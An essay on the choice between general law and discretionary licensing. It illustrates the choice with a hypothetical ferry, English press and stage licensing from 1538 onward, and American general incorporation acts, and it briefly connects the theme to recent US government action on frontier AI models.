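# General law and discretionary licensing: from the press, banks and railways to frontier AI

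## General law and discretionary licensing defined

A government that wants to control a new and powerful activity must decide whether to allow anyone who obeys the rules to take part, or only those it chooses. English governments faced this choice with printing presses, American states with corporations and banks, and both countries with railways. The United States now faces it with frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Under a general law, the legislature publishes a rule that applies to everyone in a described class and names no one. Under discretionary licensing, an official may grant or refuse permission, and published criteria do not determine the decision. Many regimes mix the two, and the word "licensing" covers arrangements that work quite differently.

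### Two distinctions

Whether a regime is general or discretionary depends on how the state decides, not when it acts. Control before the act checks conduct before anyone may start, while control after the act punishes or compensates for harm. People often confuse the two distinctions because discretionary regimes usually require permission in advance, but a general regime can require it too. A driving test, for example, comes before the driving, yet the examiner must pass everyone who meets the standard.

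Officials can also exercise discretion over an activity that has already begun. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models it had already released, and Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling them for every customer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and "post-hoc", because the order was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold of danger.

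### Four ways to run a ferry

Suppose that a river town has no bridge, and that several boatmen would like to carry passengers across.

The legislature could pass an act giving one of them, John Hale, the right to run a ferry between the two landings for thirty years at a toll of twopence. This is a special act, and American legislatures at first created corporations this way. Legislators can fit the act to the place, for example by requiring a bigger boat in winter or free passage for the mail. But a second boatman with an equally good boat needs his own act, and whether he gets one depends on the legislators' votes.

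Or the legislature could forbid all unlicensed ferries and tell a ferry board to grant licences "in the public interest". This statute looks general because it names nobody, but it leaves the board to decide which boatmen get a licence. The board may inspect the boat, but it may also consider whether Hale would lose trade or whether the applicant is a sound man, a test it could use to favour a friend. If the statute makes the town's need for a second ferry the test, the permission is called a certificate of public convenience and necessity.

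For a licence as of right, the statute lists two conditions, a sound boat and a £500 bond, which the boatman pledges and the families of drowned passengers can claim. A clerk must issue the licence to anyone who shows both. Boatmen still have to ask first, but nobody may refuse them for a reason outside the list. However, an inspector has to judge whether a boat is sound, and one who dislikes a boatman can fail his boat. The size of the bond matters even more. If it were £50,000, the statute would still name no one, but Hale might be the only boatman left on the river.

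Finally, the legislature could require no licence at all. Anyone may row passengers across, and a boatman whose carelessness drowns them pays damages. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article, argues that the general-purpose tools of the common law, which judges develop case by case, govern new technology better than purpose-made statutes, which entrench incumbents and suppress experiment. But a boatman who owns only his boat cannot pay for forty deaths, and economists consider this limit when they compare liability with regulation.

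### Five questions for classifying a regime

The same questions sort the ferry and any other regime:

1. Does the rule address a class, or a named firm?
2. Does the state publish the criteria beforehand?
3. Does an applicant who meets them have a right to approval?
4. Does the check come before the act or after it?
5. Can an independent body review the decision?

| | Act naming Hale | Licence "in the public interest" | Licence as of right | Liability only |
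|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class or named firm | Named firm | Class, but the board picks the firms | Class | Class |
| Published criteria | None | A phrase | Yes | Yes, a duty of care that courts fill in |
| Right to approval | No | No | Yes | No approval needed |
| Before or after | Before | Before | Before, with a bond for afterwards | After |
| Independent review | Very little: no court can order a second act | Of procedure more than of need | Yes | Yes, a court decides from the start |

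Counting the firms in the class helps answer the first question. A statute for "every ferry at the lower landing with more than sixty seats" names no firm, but if only one ferry qualifies, the statute is in effect a special act.

On the second question, officials sometimes reply that they cannot publish criteria without revealing secrets. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, offers a good answer from export control. For decades the US government published the thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy distinguishes a "governance process" from a "reservation of discretion" by much the same tests as the five questions, and adds a time limit, which bears on the right to approval because never replying to an applicant amounts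 to a refusal.

### The case for generality

The English jurist A. V. Dicey gave this case its classic form in *Law of the Constitution* (1885). According to Michener (1982), in *Dicey*, Gladstone was reading the book aloud in Parliament as an authority a year later. Two parts of Dicey's idea of the rule of law bear on licences. The state may make a person suffer only for a distinct breach of law established in the ordinary courts, and officials answer to the same law and the same courts as everybody else. He contrasted this with government by wide discretionary powers, which he thought left room for arbitrariness. He had in mind powers of arrest, imprisonment and expulsion rather than the powers of a ferry board. But where rowing without a licence is an offence, a board that grants or refuses licences decides who would commit an offence by rowing.

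The economist Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), extended the argument to economic policy and tried to say exactly where the line falls. He did not object to all regulation. A ban on phosphorus matches for health reasons applies to everybody, so it should be judged by comparing its costs with its gains, though he expected few such rules to prove wise. He excluded in principle decisions about who may supply a service, at what price and in what quantity, because no general rule can produce them and somebody has to choose between persons. A licence passes his test if anyone with the stated qualifications has a claim to it that an independent court will enforce, and if the grant does not depend on circumstances, such as "local need", that the licensing authority would have to judge. Hayek accepted such licences for people who sell poisons or firearms, and doubted whether even doctors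 needed more than a protected title. In the ferry example, he would allow the licence as of right and the liability rule, and reject both Hale's act and the public-interest board.

Hayek had several reasons for preferring general rules to official discretion. People can plan when they know the rules. General rules also restrain the people who make them. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Hayek's The Constitution of Liberty* (2016) emphasizes his demand that such rules apply equally to those who make and enforce them, and Hayek headed his chapter on economic policy with James Madison's remark that any law members of the House make will also apply to themselves and their friends. This reason is weaker for a ferry statute than for a criminal code, because few legislators run ferries. Hayek also wrote that authorities with discretion over monopolies soon begin to sort them into good and bad,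 and then care more about protecting the good ones than about preventing the bad. He called this the experience of all countries, so the histories of banks and railways can support or contradict it.

Hayek accepted that a measure that fails his test has to be rejected even if it is the only effective means to a desirable end. People who worry more about drownings than about favouritism will find that hard to accept. He did allow officials to destroy a farmer's cattle to stop a contagious disease, or to pull down houses in the path of a fire, provided that a court could decide whether the law required them to do exactly that.

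The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that generality was part of what makes something law. In *The Morality of Law*, he described eight ways to fail to make law. The first is to have no general rules and to settle each matter as it comes up; others include keeping the rules secret, making them retroactive and making them unclear. Fuller also doubted that court-like hearings could make up for the lack of a rule. His example was the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, when it compared rival applicants for a licence. He called such a problem "polycentric", meaning that its many considerations are so connected that settling one changes all the others. *Comparative Broadcast Licensing Procedures and the Rule of Law* (Botein, 1972) points out that Fuller never tested this criticism against the Commission's actual practice. His reasoning still holds for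 the ferry board, however, and Hayek reasoned in the same way. If the only criterion is "the public interest", a judge on appeal has no rule to apply, so a right of review is of little use.

### The case that discretion is unavoidable

In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis complained that scholars had overdeveloped the study of statutes and judge-made law and neglected the justice that police, prosecutors and administrators hand out in individual cases. He held that an official has discretion whenever the limits on the official's power leave a free choice among courses of action, including doing nothing. By that definition, every version of the ferry example involves some discretion. The inspector decides what counts as rot, and if careless rowing is a crime, a prosecutor decides which careless boatman to charge. So Davis took discretion as given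 and proposed to limit it by confining what officials may decide, having them publish their policies and reasons, and having someone else check their decisions.

Hayek and Davis largely agree about the inspector, since Hayek too accepted limited discretion in applying a rule. They disagree about the ferry board. For Hayek, good procedure cannot make a power to choose operators according to need acceptable. Davis's remedies would keep the board but require it to explain its decisions.

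### General and specific permits

American lawyers later clarified the middle ground in a debate over permits. In 1995 the law professor Richard Epstein attacked the "permit power", by which a legislature forbids an activity and lets an agency authorise it on the agency's own terms. He called it a "racket" and a complete inversion of the proper distribution of legal power. In *The Permit Power Revisited* (2014), Biber and Ruhl agreed that the power is vast and ripe for abuse, but thought most of his attack was a caricature because it left out how much permits differ.

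A shorter version under the same title, Biber and Ruhl (2016), sets out the differences. It defines a permit as an agency's permission to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. The statute must authorise the agency to grant permission, the agency must have discretion over the grant, and the courts must be able to review it. Hale's act falls outside this definition because a legislature passed it. So does the liability rule, because it prohibits nobody from starting. Permits fall between outright exemption and outright prohibition, and range from specific to general.

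Where a specific permit is required, an activity is unlawful until the agency approves it. The applicant submits extensive information, the agency assesses it and negotiates terms, the public comments, and the agency issues an order that may be challenged in court. With a general permit, the agency writes one permit in advance for a whole category of activity, and anyone in the category may proceed unless the agency withdraws its approval. Only some general permits require a notice of intent. The agency's work shifts to the beginning, when it must determine whether the category as a whole is likely to do significant harm.

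The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, likens general permits to rules because everyone who meets the qualifications is entitled to act. General permits are therefore close to a licence as of right, but the agency can still treat a particular project individually or revoke the general permit altogether, though revocation may require a public hearing first.

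Biber and Ruhl choose between general and specific permits by looking at how much harm the activity risks and how much one instance differs from the next. Rowing boats on a slow river pose little risk and vary little, so they call for a general permit. Large ferries crossing very different estuaries pose a high risk and vary a lot, which favours specific permits, since a condition that saves lives at one crossing may be useless at another. Activities that are high on one factor and low on the other get an intermediate kind of permit. An agency may depart from these defaults, for instance where specific permits would shut out small businesses, but they warn against doing so merely because the regulated parties object.

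Their account supports both sides of the older dispute. Specific permits do protect incumbents. Filling in forms and finding out which permits one needs are largely fixed costs, which weigh most on small firms, and a firm that already holds a permit can renew it cheaply. An agency can also misuse a specific permit to keep a rival out. Yet specific permits also tend to give outsiders, such as the fishermen downstream, a hearing that they would not get when a boatman uses a general permit. Agencies can misuse general permits too, by allowing damage under them. Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, accepted the theory but replied that in environmental practice agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers often abuse general permits.

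Regulation without permits can also give officials wide discretion. An agency can leave a broad prohibition on the books, issue no permits and decline to prosecute most violations. Biber and Ruhl observe that this leaves regulated parties in tremendous uncertainty. Everyone who does what the law prohibits is still technically an offender, and an official chooses whom to pursue.

### Four outcomes

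Classifying a regime does not show whether it worked. Four outcomes make a comparison possible across activities as different as printing and railways.

The first outcomes are entry and output, meaning how many boats cross the river, how many people they carry and at what fare. Favouritism means granting permission because of friendship, party or payment. It is harder to observe because a board seldom records that it refused a man for his politics, so the evidence is often indirect, such as a rush of new operators once the board loses its power to refuse. Harm to third parties covers harm to anyone who doesn't run the activity, such as passengers who drown or a fisherman whose nets the ferry cuts.

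The last outcome is the ease of correcting mistakes. A regime can mistakenly let in a dangerous operator or keep out a good one. The first mistake comes to light when someone dies and an inquest is held, but the second may leave no trace, so Hayek thought nobody can fully count the new developments that a regulation prevents. The forms also differ in how quickly mistakes can be corrected. A ferry board can withdraw a bad licence in an afternoon if it is willing to. A bond set at the wrong figure is wrong for every boatman until the legislature amends the statute. Hale's act may bind the town for thirty years unless it contains a power of repeal.

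## The English press: from licensing to general law, 1538–1792

England licensed printing for most of the period from 1538 to 1695, then let the system lapse and never restored it. The press is therefore one of the few activities for which we can compare discretionary licensing with general law in the same country. But nobody planned the change as an experiment, and the law that replaced licensing was often harsh.

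### Licensers and Stationers

In 1538 Henry VIII banned the printing of any book in English until the Privy Council, or someone the king had appointed, had examined it. In 1557 Philip and Mary gave the Stationers' Company, a London guild, a monopoly on printing outside a few places with royal permission, such as the two universities. UWM Libraries' *Expiration of the Licensing Act* puts the guild's membership at 97 freemen and describes the grant as a remedy against "seditious and heretical books". A member who entered a title in the Company's register obtained the sole right to print it. The Company's officers searched for illegal presses with the Crown's backing, and they had a commercial reason to do so because those presses competed with the Company's members.

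The Star Chamber, a court of privy councillors and judges that sat without a jury, tightened these controls by decree. In 1586 it confined printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge, made the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London the chief licensers, and barred new presses until the two thought the number had fallen far enough. According to Liberty Fund's *Milton and Freedom of Speech*, the decree of 1637 allowed only twenty master printers in London, the King's printer and the two university printers to have presses, and limited most of the twenty to two each. The licenser received two manuscript copies of every book and kept one, so that nobody could alter the text after he had approved it.

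Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and the decree lost its force. Large numbers of pamphlets followed, many of them against Parliament. In June 1643 Parliament passed its own licensing ordinance.

### Milton's "Areopagitica"

John Milton attacked that ordinance in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet addressed to Parliament and published without a licence. He argued that Athens and Rome had punished some books after they appeared, but that the Inquisition and the Council of Trent had invented the practice of examining every book beforehand, which no Protestant parliament should want to copy. He then defended reading bad books because, he said, readers learn to recognise error by meeting it, and virtue is unproven until it has faced temptation.

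He next argued that licensing could not work. A state that wanted to keep out every corrupting influence would have to license songs, dances, lutes and conversation as well. Even with the ordinance in force, a royalist newsbook was reaching London readers fresh from the press. And anyone learned enough to judge books would hate to spend his days reading whatever manuscripts arrived, so the licensers would soon be "ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary".

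Finally, Milton thought that licensing would hold back learning. An author who had a better idea while his book was at the press would have to go back to the licenser for permission to print it, and the printer would not wait. Milton had visited Galileo in Italy, and described him as a prisoner of the Inquisition for disagreeing with the Church's licensers about astronomy.

Milton wanted the press to remain subject to law, but with control after the act. He excluded Catholic works from toleration, supported a rule that books carry the printer's name, and accepted that the state could burn a harmful book after publication. Parliament ignored him, and in 1651 he was himself licensing a government newsbook. His point about the quality of licensers outlasted his theological arguments, and critics were still making it fifty years later.

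### The Licensing Act of 1662

After the Restoration, Charles II told the Commons through his Secretary of State that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped cause the civil war. The resulting Licensing Act 1662 was in substance the decree of 1637, now with Parliament's authority (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*).

*An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, as reproduced by British History Online, divided the licensing of books by subject. The Lord Chancellor and the chief judges licensed books on the common law. A Secretary of State licensed histories of the realm and anything on affairs of state, and the Earl Marshal licensed heraldry. The Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London licensed everything else, including divinity, medicine and philosophy, except that the universities could license books for their own presses. The licenser had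 to certify that the book contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England or the government, "or contrary to good life or good manners". The Act set no deadline for his decision, fixed no fee and gave a refused author no appeal.

A second set of rules limited who could print. The number of master printers was to fall to twenty through death or forfeiture, not counting the King's and the universities' printers, and the Archbishop and the Bishop would then fill any vacancy. Each new master gave a bond of £300 not to print unlicensed books. The Stationers' wardens, with a constable, could search any house or shop in the trade when they saw fit, and so could royal messengers with a warrant. A printer was barred from the trade for three years for a first offence and for life for a second. The judges could also impose a fine, imprisonment or corporal punishment short of death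 or the loss of a limb.

The Act covered everyone in the trade except John Streater, a stationer. A special proviso let him go on printing "as if this Act had never beene made".

The system was expensive, and printers evaded it. Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor of the Press in 1663, complained that the Stationers who were supposed to catch illegal printers were often printing illegally themselves. Parliament let the Act expire in 1679 and revived it in 1685. *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered* (Robertson, 2020) cites a 1693 petition that put the cost of licensing at £20 to £40 a year for each bookseller or printer, who passed it on to readers. That year eleven members of the House of Lords protested that the Act left learning to "the arbitrary will and Pleasure of a mercenary, and perhaps ignorant Licenser".

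A cautious licenser had a reason to refuse books, because he was more likely to be blamed for approving the wrong one than for refusing a good one. On 11 January 1693 the licenser Edmund Bohun approved a pamphlet which argued that William and Mary ruled by conquest. It caused an outcry, and by 28 January he had lost his post.

### Why the Act lapsed in 1695

The Act was due to expire again in 1695. A Commons committee recommended renewing it along with other laws, but on 11 February the House removed it from the list without a division. The Lords put it back. On 17 April Edward Clarke, the member for Taunton, presented eighteen reasons for refusing to renew it, which British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* prints in full. The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired on 3 May.

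| Complaint | Reasons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly and limits on trade | 2, 3, 4, 8, 10, 11, 12 | The Stationers held the rights to most of the classics and sold bad editions at an "extravagant Price" |
| Power to hold up imports | 5, 6 | Inspectors had no deadline, so an importer's books might "rot and perish" |
| Duties that nobody could perform | 7, 13, 14 | A customs officer could not open a packet of books without inspectors, but could not know that it held books until he opened it |
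| Penalties | 1, 17 | The Act punished trade offences severely but left sedition to the common law |
| Fees | 9 | The Act did not fix the licenser's fee, which had led to "great Oppression" |
| Undefined terms | 15 | The Act banned "offensive" books without saying which they were |
| Searches | 16 | Messengers could search any man's house by day or night |
| Favouritism | 18 | The Commons saw no reason to treat Streater differently from other subjects |

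The Commons did not deny in any of its eighteen complaints that the state may examine a book before publication, and seven are mainly about trade. The complaints about deadlines, fees, the word "offensive" and Streater are objections to discretion and would apply equally to a board that licensed ferries, so the list can't be divided simply into free speech and commerce. The complaint about "offensive" books comes closest to free speech. The Commons observed that the word meant whatever the government of the day wanted, so if James II, a Catholic, had kept his throne, the licensers would have been suppressing books against Catholicism.

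Much of this came from Clarke's friend John Locke, who had circulated a memorandum against the Act in December 1694. Locke was harshest on the Stationers, a "lazy, ignorant" company whose control over the classical authors, he said, made books expensive and inaccurate. Dutch booksellers, who had no such restraints, sold theirs far more cheaply. He thought it absurd for anyone to own the works of writers who had died before printing existed, and suggested that rights bought from living authors should end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing.

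He also opposed licensing itself. Terms as broad as the Act's, he wrote, allowed nothing through except what suited the "humors" of whoever governed church or state, and such people had once thought it heresy to say that the far side of the earth was inhabited. He argued that a man should be free to print whatever he might say aloud, and answer for either if he broke the law. Gagging him in case he talked sedition was as unreasonable as tying his hands in case he used violence. The Commons adopted his point about vague terms but left out his point about gagging.

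Historians disagree about what this proves. Macaulay wrote in the nineteenth century that the Commons had said nothing on the great question of principle, and many later scholars have agreed. Deazley thinks both Locke's and the Commons' arguments had little to do with freedom of speech. Robertson replies that the trade complaints and the hostility to licensers came from the same people, often in the same sentence. He cites a March 1695 letter to Locke in which Clarke and a colleague noted that supporters of the Act preferred to talk about literary property, since "property" was a popular word and "Licenser is not". Kazan, in a thesis, points instead to changing views of the king's power to grant monopolies and to the institutions of public credit that grew up after 1694.

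Robertson shows that members disliked licensers, but they did not necessarily intend to free the press. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* records that on 3 April 1695, two weeks before Clarke read out his reasons, a separate bill to regulate printing was in committee. The House was still considering another Act while it rejected this one, but the session ended before a replacement became law.

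### The attempts to bring licensing back

Parliament's next actions are better evidence of what it wanted, because by then members could see an unlicensed press at work. Within months a Secretary of State complained that London "swarmes with seditious Pamphletts". Most of the clergy wanted licensing back, and their assembly, Convocation, asked for new controls in 1705 and 1711. Barber's *Why don't those lazy priests answer the book?* stresses how many people disliked the freed press and lobbied for prosecutions.

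Every bill failed. The Commons rejected one in 1699 because, according to William Cowper, who was present, members thought it "contrary to the Liberty of a free people" to make any one person the judge of what was fit to publish. Thomas Tenison, the Archbishop of Canterbury, tried several milder bills without licensing, but he wrote in 1704 that these also failed, simply "because they were bills of restraint". Another printing bill got no further than a second reading in 1712.

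Some of the failed proposals tried to keep a check before printing while removing the discretion. Lewis Maidwell suggested in 1700 that an official register every title before printing without being allowed to read the book. An anonymous young lawyer wanted the Act of 1662 restored with more licensers, no fees and a time limit on their decisions. His proposal was close to the structured discretion that Davis would recommend two and a half centuries later.

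The case for licensing rested on timing. A pamphlet of 1699 argued that punishment came only after the infection had spread, whereas a licenser "stops the Contagion in the very Spring or Fountain". John Oldmixon, a Whig pamphleteer, wanted a harsh crackdown on sedition but argued against this view in 1714. He wrote that pamphlets work slowly, that one often undoes the effect of another, and that the state can find and punish the printer. Much of the dispute over whether to impose control before or after the act depends on whether those three claims are true, and an activity for which they are false would need a different answer.

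Party politics probably mattered as much as argument. Whigs and Tories alternated in office, and each could imagine the other appointing the licenser. Daniel Defoe observed in 1709 that even high-church Tories knew the nation would not accept a licenser. The historian Alan Downie gives more weight to ministers' success in managing opinion through friendly newspapers, which made licensing less necessary.

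### The law that took its place

Ministers now relied mainly on seditious libel, the common-law crime of publishing something that tended to bring the government into contempt. Anyone could print without permission, and a court decided afterwards whether they had committed a crime. In form this was the kind of general law that Dicey would later praise. But the definition was hardly clearer than "offensive", and truth was no defence. Judges told juries to decide only whether the accused had published the words and whether the words meant what the prosecution alleged. The judge decided whether the words were criminal. The Attorney General could also bring a charge without a grand jury's approval.

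Penalties could be severe. Defoe stood in the pillory and went to prison for a 1702 satire on the treatment of religious dissenters (Literary Encyclopedia, *Lapse of the Licensing Act*, 2005). Other laws covered blasphemy and treason. About 25 years after licensing ended, the government executed John Matthews, a nineteen-year-old printer's apprentice, under a treason statute for producing a pamphlet in favour of the exiled Stuarts. The licensing Act had expressly ruled out the death penalty.

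Officials could no longer decide who might print, but they still chose whom to prosecute, and their choices followed politics. After the Stuart rising of 1715, the Whig ministry pursued Tory newspapers and pamphlets with particular vigour. Printers understood the risk, and some publishers avoided trouble by making themselves useful to the government. In 1696 George Ridpath, owner of the newspaper the *Flying Post*, assured the politician Robert Harley that he was "well-affected to the government" and would gladly answer libels against it in his pages. His paper survived.

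The Stamp Act of 1712 worked through price, much like the oversized ferry bond. It charged a halfpenny on each copy of a newspaper of half a sheet or less, a penny on a full sheet, and a shilling on every advertisement. No official could refuse a stamp to a printer who paid, but the duty hit cheap papers hardest and closed a number of them, until publishers found that a paper long enough to count as a pamphlet paid much less. Parliament closed this loophole in 1725 and later raised the rates several times.

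The Statute of Anne (1710) turned the other half of the old system, the Stationers' property in books, from a guild privilege into something very like a licence as of right. It gave authors, or whoever bought their rights, fourteen years of protection, and another fourteen if the author was still alive when the first term ended. Owners of rights in existing books got twenty-one years. Books were still registered at Stationers' Hall, but anyone could register, and if the clerk refused, the owner could get the same protection by advertising the refusal in the official *Gazette*.

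Searches took longest to bring under control. In May 1695 the government's own law officers advised that, without the Act, nobody could issue a general warrant to search houses for presses, and that each search needed specific information given on oath. Secretaries of State still issued general warrants for almost seventy years, because officials could ignore the law until someone had the money and nerve to sue. In 1762 the king's messengers, on a warrant from Lord Halifax, broke into the house of John Entick, who wrote for an opposition paper, and spent four hours going through his papers. The warrant named Entick but let the messengers take whatever papers they found. Entick sued them for trespass, as he could have sued any other intruder, and a jury set his damages at £300. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765) Lord Camden upheld his claim. He held that no statute or precedent authorised such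 a warrant, that long practice could not supply the missing authority, and that state necessity was no defence.

Four years later William Blackstone summed up the English position in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*. He wrote that liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and that a person who publishes something criminal must take the consequences. He argued that bringing back a licenser would make one man, with his prejudices, the judge of every disputed point in learning, religion and government. His rule became the starting point for American law on prior restraint. The rule is narrow, since a country without licensing could satisfy it and still imprison many journalists for what they published.

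Fox's Libel Act of 1792 dealt with part of that problem by allowing juries in libel cases to give a verdict on the whole matter, including whether the words were criminal. A minister who wanted a conviction now had to persuade a jury on that question too, but this was not always difficult. In December of the same year, a jury convicted Thomas Paine in his absence for the second part of *Rights of Man*. Truth did not become a defence to criminal libel until 1843, and even then the publisher had to show that publication was for the public benefit.

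### What happened to printing

Printers did not wait for the formalities. One who did not belong to the Stationers' Company set up in Bristol in April 1695, before the Act had even expired. Others followed in towns such as Birmingham, Chester and Salisbury. In London, the number of presses grew fivefold over the eighteenth century. No good count of printers for the years around 1695 was found, so the best measure of output is the number of titles that survive. Robertson took these figures from the English Short Title Catalogue, a database of early printed works:

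| Year | Titles |
|---|---|
| 1670 | 1,434 |
| 1675 | 1,372 |
| 1687 | 1,457 |
| 1691–94 (yearly average) | 1,749 |
| 1715 | 3,001 |
| 1718 | 2,112 |

Newspapers grew faster than this suggests, because the catalogue counts each periodical once, however many issues it published. In 1642, when controls had collapsed during the civil war, 64 periodicals produced 367 issues. In 1700 half as many periodicals produced four times as many issues, and in 1710 19 periodicals produced more than 2,300. Readers could now expect a paper to appear regularly, which is hard to arrange if a licenser may hold the copy for a week.

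It is less clear how much of this growth came from the end of licensing. Output had already risen after the Revolution of 1688, while the Act was still in force. From 1694 a new law required frequent elections, and each one prompted many pamphlets. The fall after 1715 came soon after Parliament lengthened the gap between elections to seven years, although ministers were also prosecuting more Tory papers. Scotland's printing trade flourished in the same years even though Scotland kept its own system of press control, including a new licensing measure in 1697. Demand for news was rising in both countries.

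The kinds of books published are stronger evidence that licensing had an effect. Works that questioned the Trinity or revealed religion multiplied in the 1690s, and authors whom the old licensers would never have approved found publishers. Locke first mentioned his unorthodox book, *The Reasonableness of Christianity*, in a letter written a week after the Act expired. Two years later a Middlesex grand jury denounced it as an offence, but the book was already on sale and Locke was not punished.

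Licensing had not kept the peace very well. Its supporters constantly complained of secret presses, and the first item on the Commons' list in 1695 was that the Act had failed in its purpose. The unlicensed press did carry Stuart propaganda, but England had a rebellion under licensing in 1685 as well as one after it ended, in 1715. Matthew Tindal, a freethinking lawyer, argued in 1698 that licensing could itself do harm. Under James II, he wrote, licensers had approved only books that magnified royal power, and people had to learn of the danger from illegal pamphlets.

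### The stage, which stayed under licence

Parliament, by contrast, subjected plays to licensing by statute in 1737. Henry Fielding and others had been mocking the prime minister, Robert Walpole, on the London stage, and Walpole obtained an Act that required theatres to send every new play to the Lord Chamberlain, an officer of the royal household, at least fourteen days before the first performance. The Lord Chamberlain could forbid a play whenever he thought fit, without giving a reason. The Act also protected the two theatres with royal patents, Drury Lane and Covent Garden, and closed Fielding's theatre. Lord Chesterfield opposed the bill, arguing that any restraint on players should come from the known laws that bound other subjects.

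A play could now be legal to print but illegal to perform. In 1739 the Lord Chamberlain banned Henry Brooke's *Gustavus Vasa*, in which a Swedish hero overthrows a tyrant and his scheming minister, and Brooke published it by subscription instead. Bernard Shaw printed *Mrs Warren's Profession*, a play about prostitution, in 1898, but no British theatre could perform it publicly until the 1920s. Fielding left the theatre and turned to novels, which needed no licence.

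An Act of 1843 ended the monopoly of the patent theatres and allowed the Lord Chamberlain to refuse a play only to protect good manners, decorum or the public peace, which in practice covered almost any objection. Licensing lasted another 125 years, partly because theatre managers liked it. Before a parliamentary committee in 1909, playwrights called for the censor to be abolished, but most managers wanted to keep him. A licence made a play reasonably safe from prosecution and from interference by local authorities, and managers wanted that assurance before they spent money on a production. Printers had faced the risk of prosecution without the protection of a licence since 1695, and few of them asked for licensing to return.

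Parliament abolished the Lord Chamberlain's power over plays in 1968 and put them under the ordinary law of obscenity. It required the Attorney General's consent for any prosecution, so that a private complainant could not close a show on his own.

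## Corporate charters: from special acts to general incorporation, 1790–1870

England stopped licensing the press when one statute lapsed. American states widened access to business incorporation more slowly, and for decades many of them let promoters either ask the legislature for a special act or file papers under a general law. Promoters' choices between the two are good evidence of how much they valued each.

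### What a charter gave its holders

A charter turned a group of investors into a single legal person that could own property and go to court in its own name. If the charter granted perpetual life, the company also survived the death of any investor. In an ordinary partnership, each partner could lose everything he owned to the firm's creditors. Limited liability capped that loss, but early legislatures often withheld it, along with perpetual life. According to Butler (1985), in *Nineteenth-Century Jurisdictional Competition in the Granting of Corporate Privileges*, it was unclear whether shareholders were personally liable when a charter did not mention liability, until a federal court held in 1824 that they were not.

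Legislators granted further privileges when they wanted something built, because voters disliked taxes and private investors would pay for a road or a canal if they expected a return. *Corporations and American Democracy* (Lamoreaux and Novak, 2017) explains that turnpike, bridge and canal companies typically received a monopoly of the tolls and the power to buy land compulsorily. In 1791 New Jersey let a textile company, the Society for Useful Manufactures, raise money by lottery and excused its workers from taxes and military service.

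Legislatures that granted a corporation too much in its charter found it hard to take back. In the *Dartmouth College* case (1819), the Supreme Court held that a charter was a contract, which the state could not change on its own. Legislators responded by writing reservation clauses into new charters so they could impose further rules later.

### Getting a charter from the legislature

A company's promoters petitioned the legislature, usually through their local member. A committee considered the petition and reported a bill that named the company and its founders and set its capital and permitted business. Both houses then voted on it like any other bill. *From Special Privilege to General Utility* (Hamill 1999) describes the charter as essentially a private bill.

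A legislator who wanted a charter for his own constituents had little reason to oppose anyone else's, so legislatures often passed special bills in large batches that few members had examined. Existing companies lobbied against better terms for their rivals. Some promoters paid bribes, and the worst corruption involved bank charters, which were the most valuable.

Charters were only some of the favours that legislatures traded. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2016) found in *States, Not Nation* that at most twenty of the 250 acts Pennsylvania passed in its 1831–32 session applied generally. One act made John Rutherford's two sons legitimate, another dissolved the marriage of Henry and Mary Ann Stille, and many others created companies, schools and charities.

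Some legislatures tried to save time by passing a general regulating statute, which set standard powers and restrictions for every company they chartered. A new charter then needed only the details specific to that company. This made the terms more uniform, but promoters still had to win a vote in the legislature, and those with enough influence could get special terms.

### New York's act of 1811

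In 1811 New York passed a general incorporation act that let manufacturers form companies without a vote of the legislature. Embargoes before the War of 1812 had cut off European goods, and Americans wanted to make their own. New York had chartered only three manufacturing companies before 1809, but it chartered twenty-five in the next two years (Hilt 2017, *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*). Under the act, founders filed a certificate giving the company's particulars. The company existed once an official had recorded the certificate, and nobody had to decide whether the state needed the company.

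This was close to a licence as of right, but the conditions were strict. Only the industries listed in the act could use it. A company's capital was limited to $100,000 and its life to twenty years. It could have up to nine directors, all of them shareholders and residents of New York, and each share carried one vote. The act limited shareholders' liability "to the extent of their respective shares", which the state's courts eventually took to mean double liability, so a shareholder who had put in $500 could lose that and owe creditors another $500.

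The legislature took much of this from charters it had recently granted, so it was offering its usual terms to any manufacturer on the list. It kept its discretion over larger companies and other industries. Sixty-nine manufacturing companies incorporated under the act between 1840 and 1845, and only nine did so by special act.

### The spread of general acts

Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois soon copied New York's act, then repealed their versions. Historians do not fully know why, or how many companies had used them. Most states passed general acts only after 1845. Hilt searched every state's session laws and codes for its first general act for manufacturers, and found several that earlier historians had missed. The table follows his list and counts New York's act throughout.

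| Years | States passing an act | Acts in force at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1811–35 | New York; Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois (all later repealed) | 1 |
| 1836–45 | Pennsylvania, Connecticut, Michigan | 4 |
| 1846–49 | Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois again; Georgia, Iowa, Louisiana, Wisconsin, Missouri | 12 |
| 1850–59 | Fifteen more, including Massachusetts, Indiana, California and Virginia | 27 |

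By 1860, 27 of 32 states and organised territories had a general incorporation act, and more than 90 per cent of the population lived in them, up from about 30 per cent in 1845.

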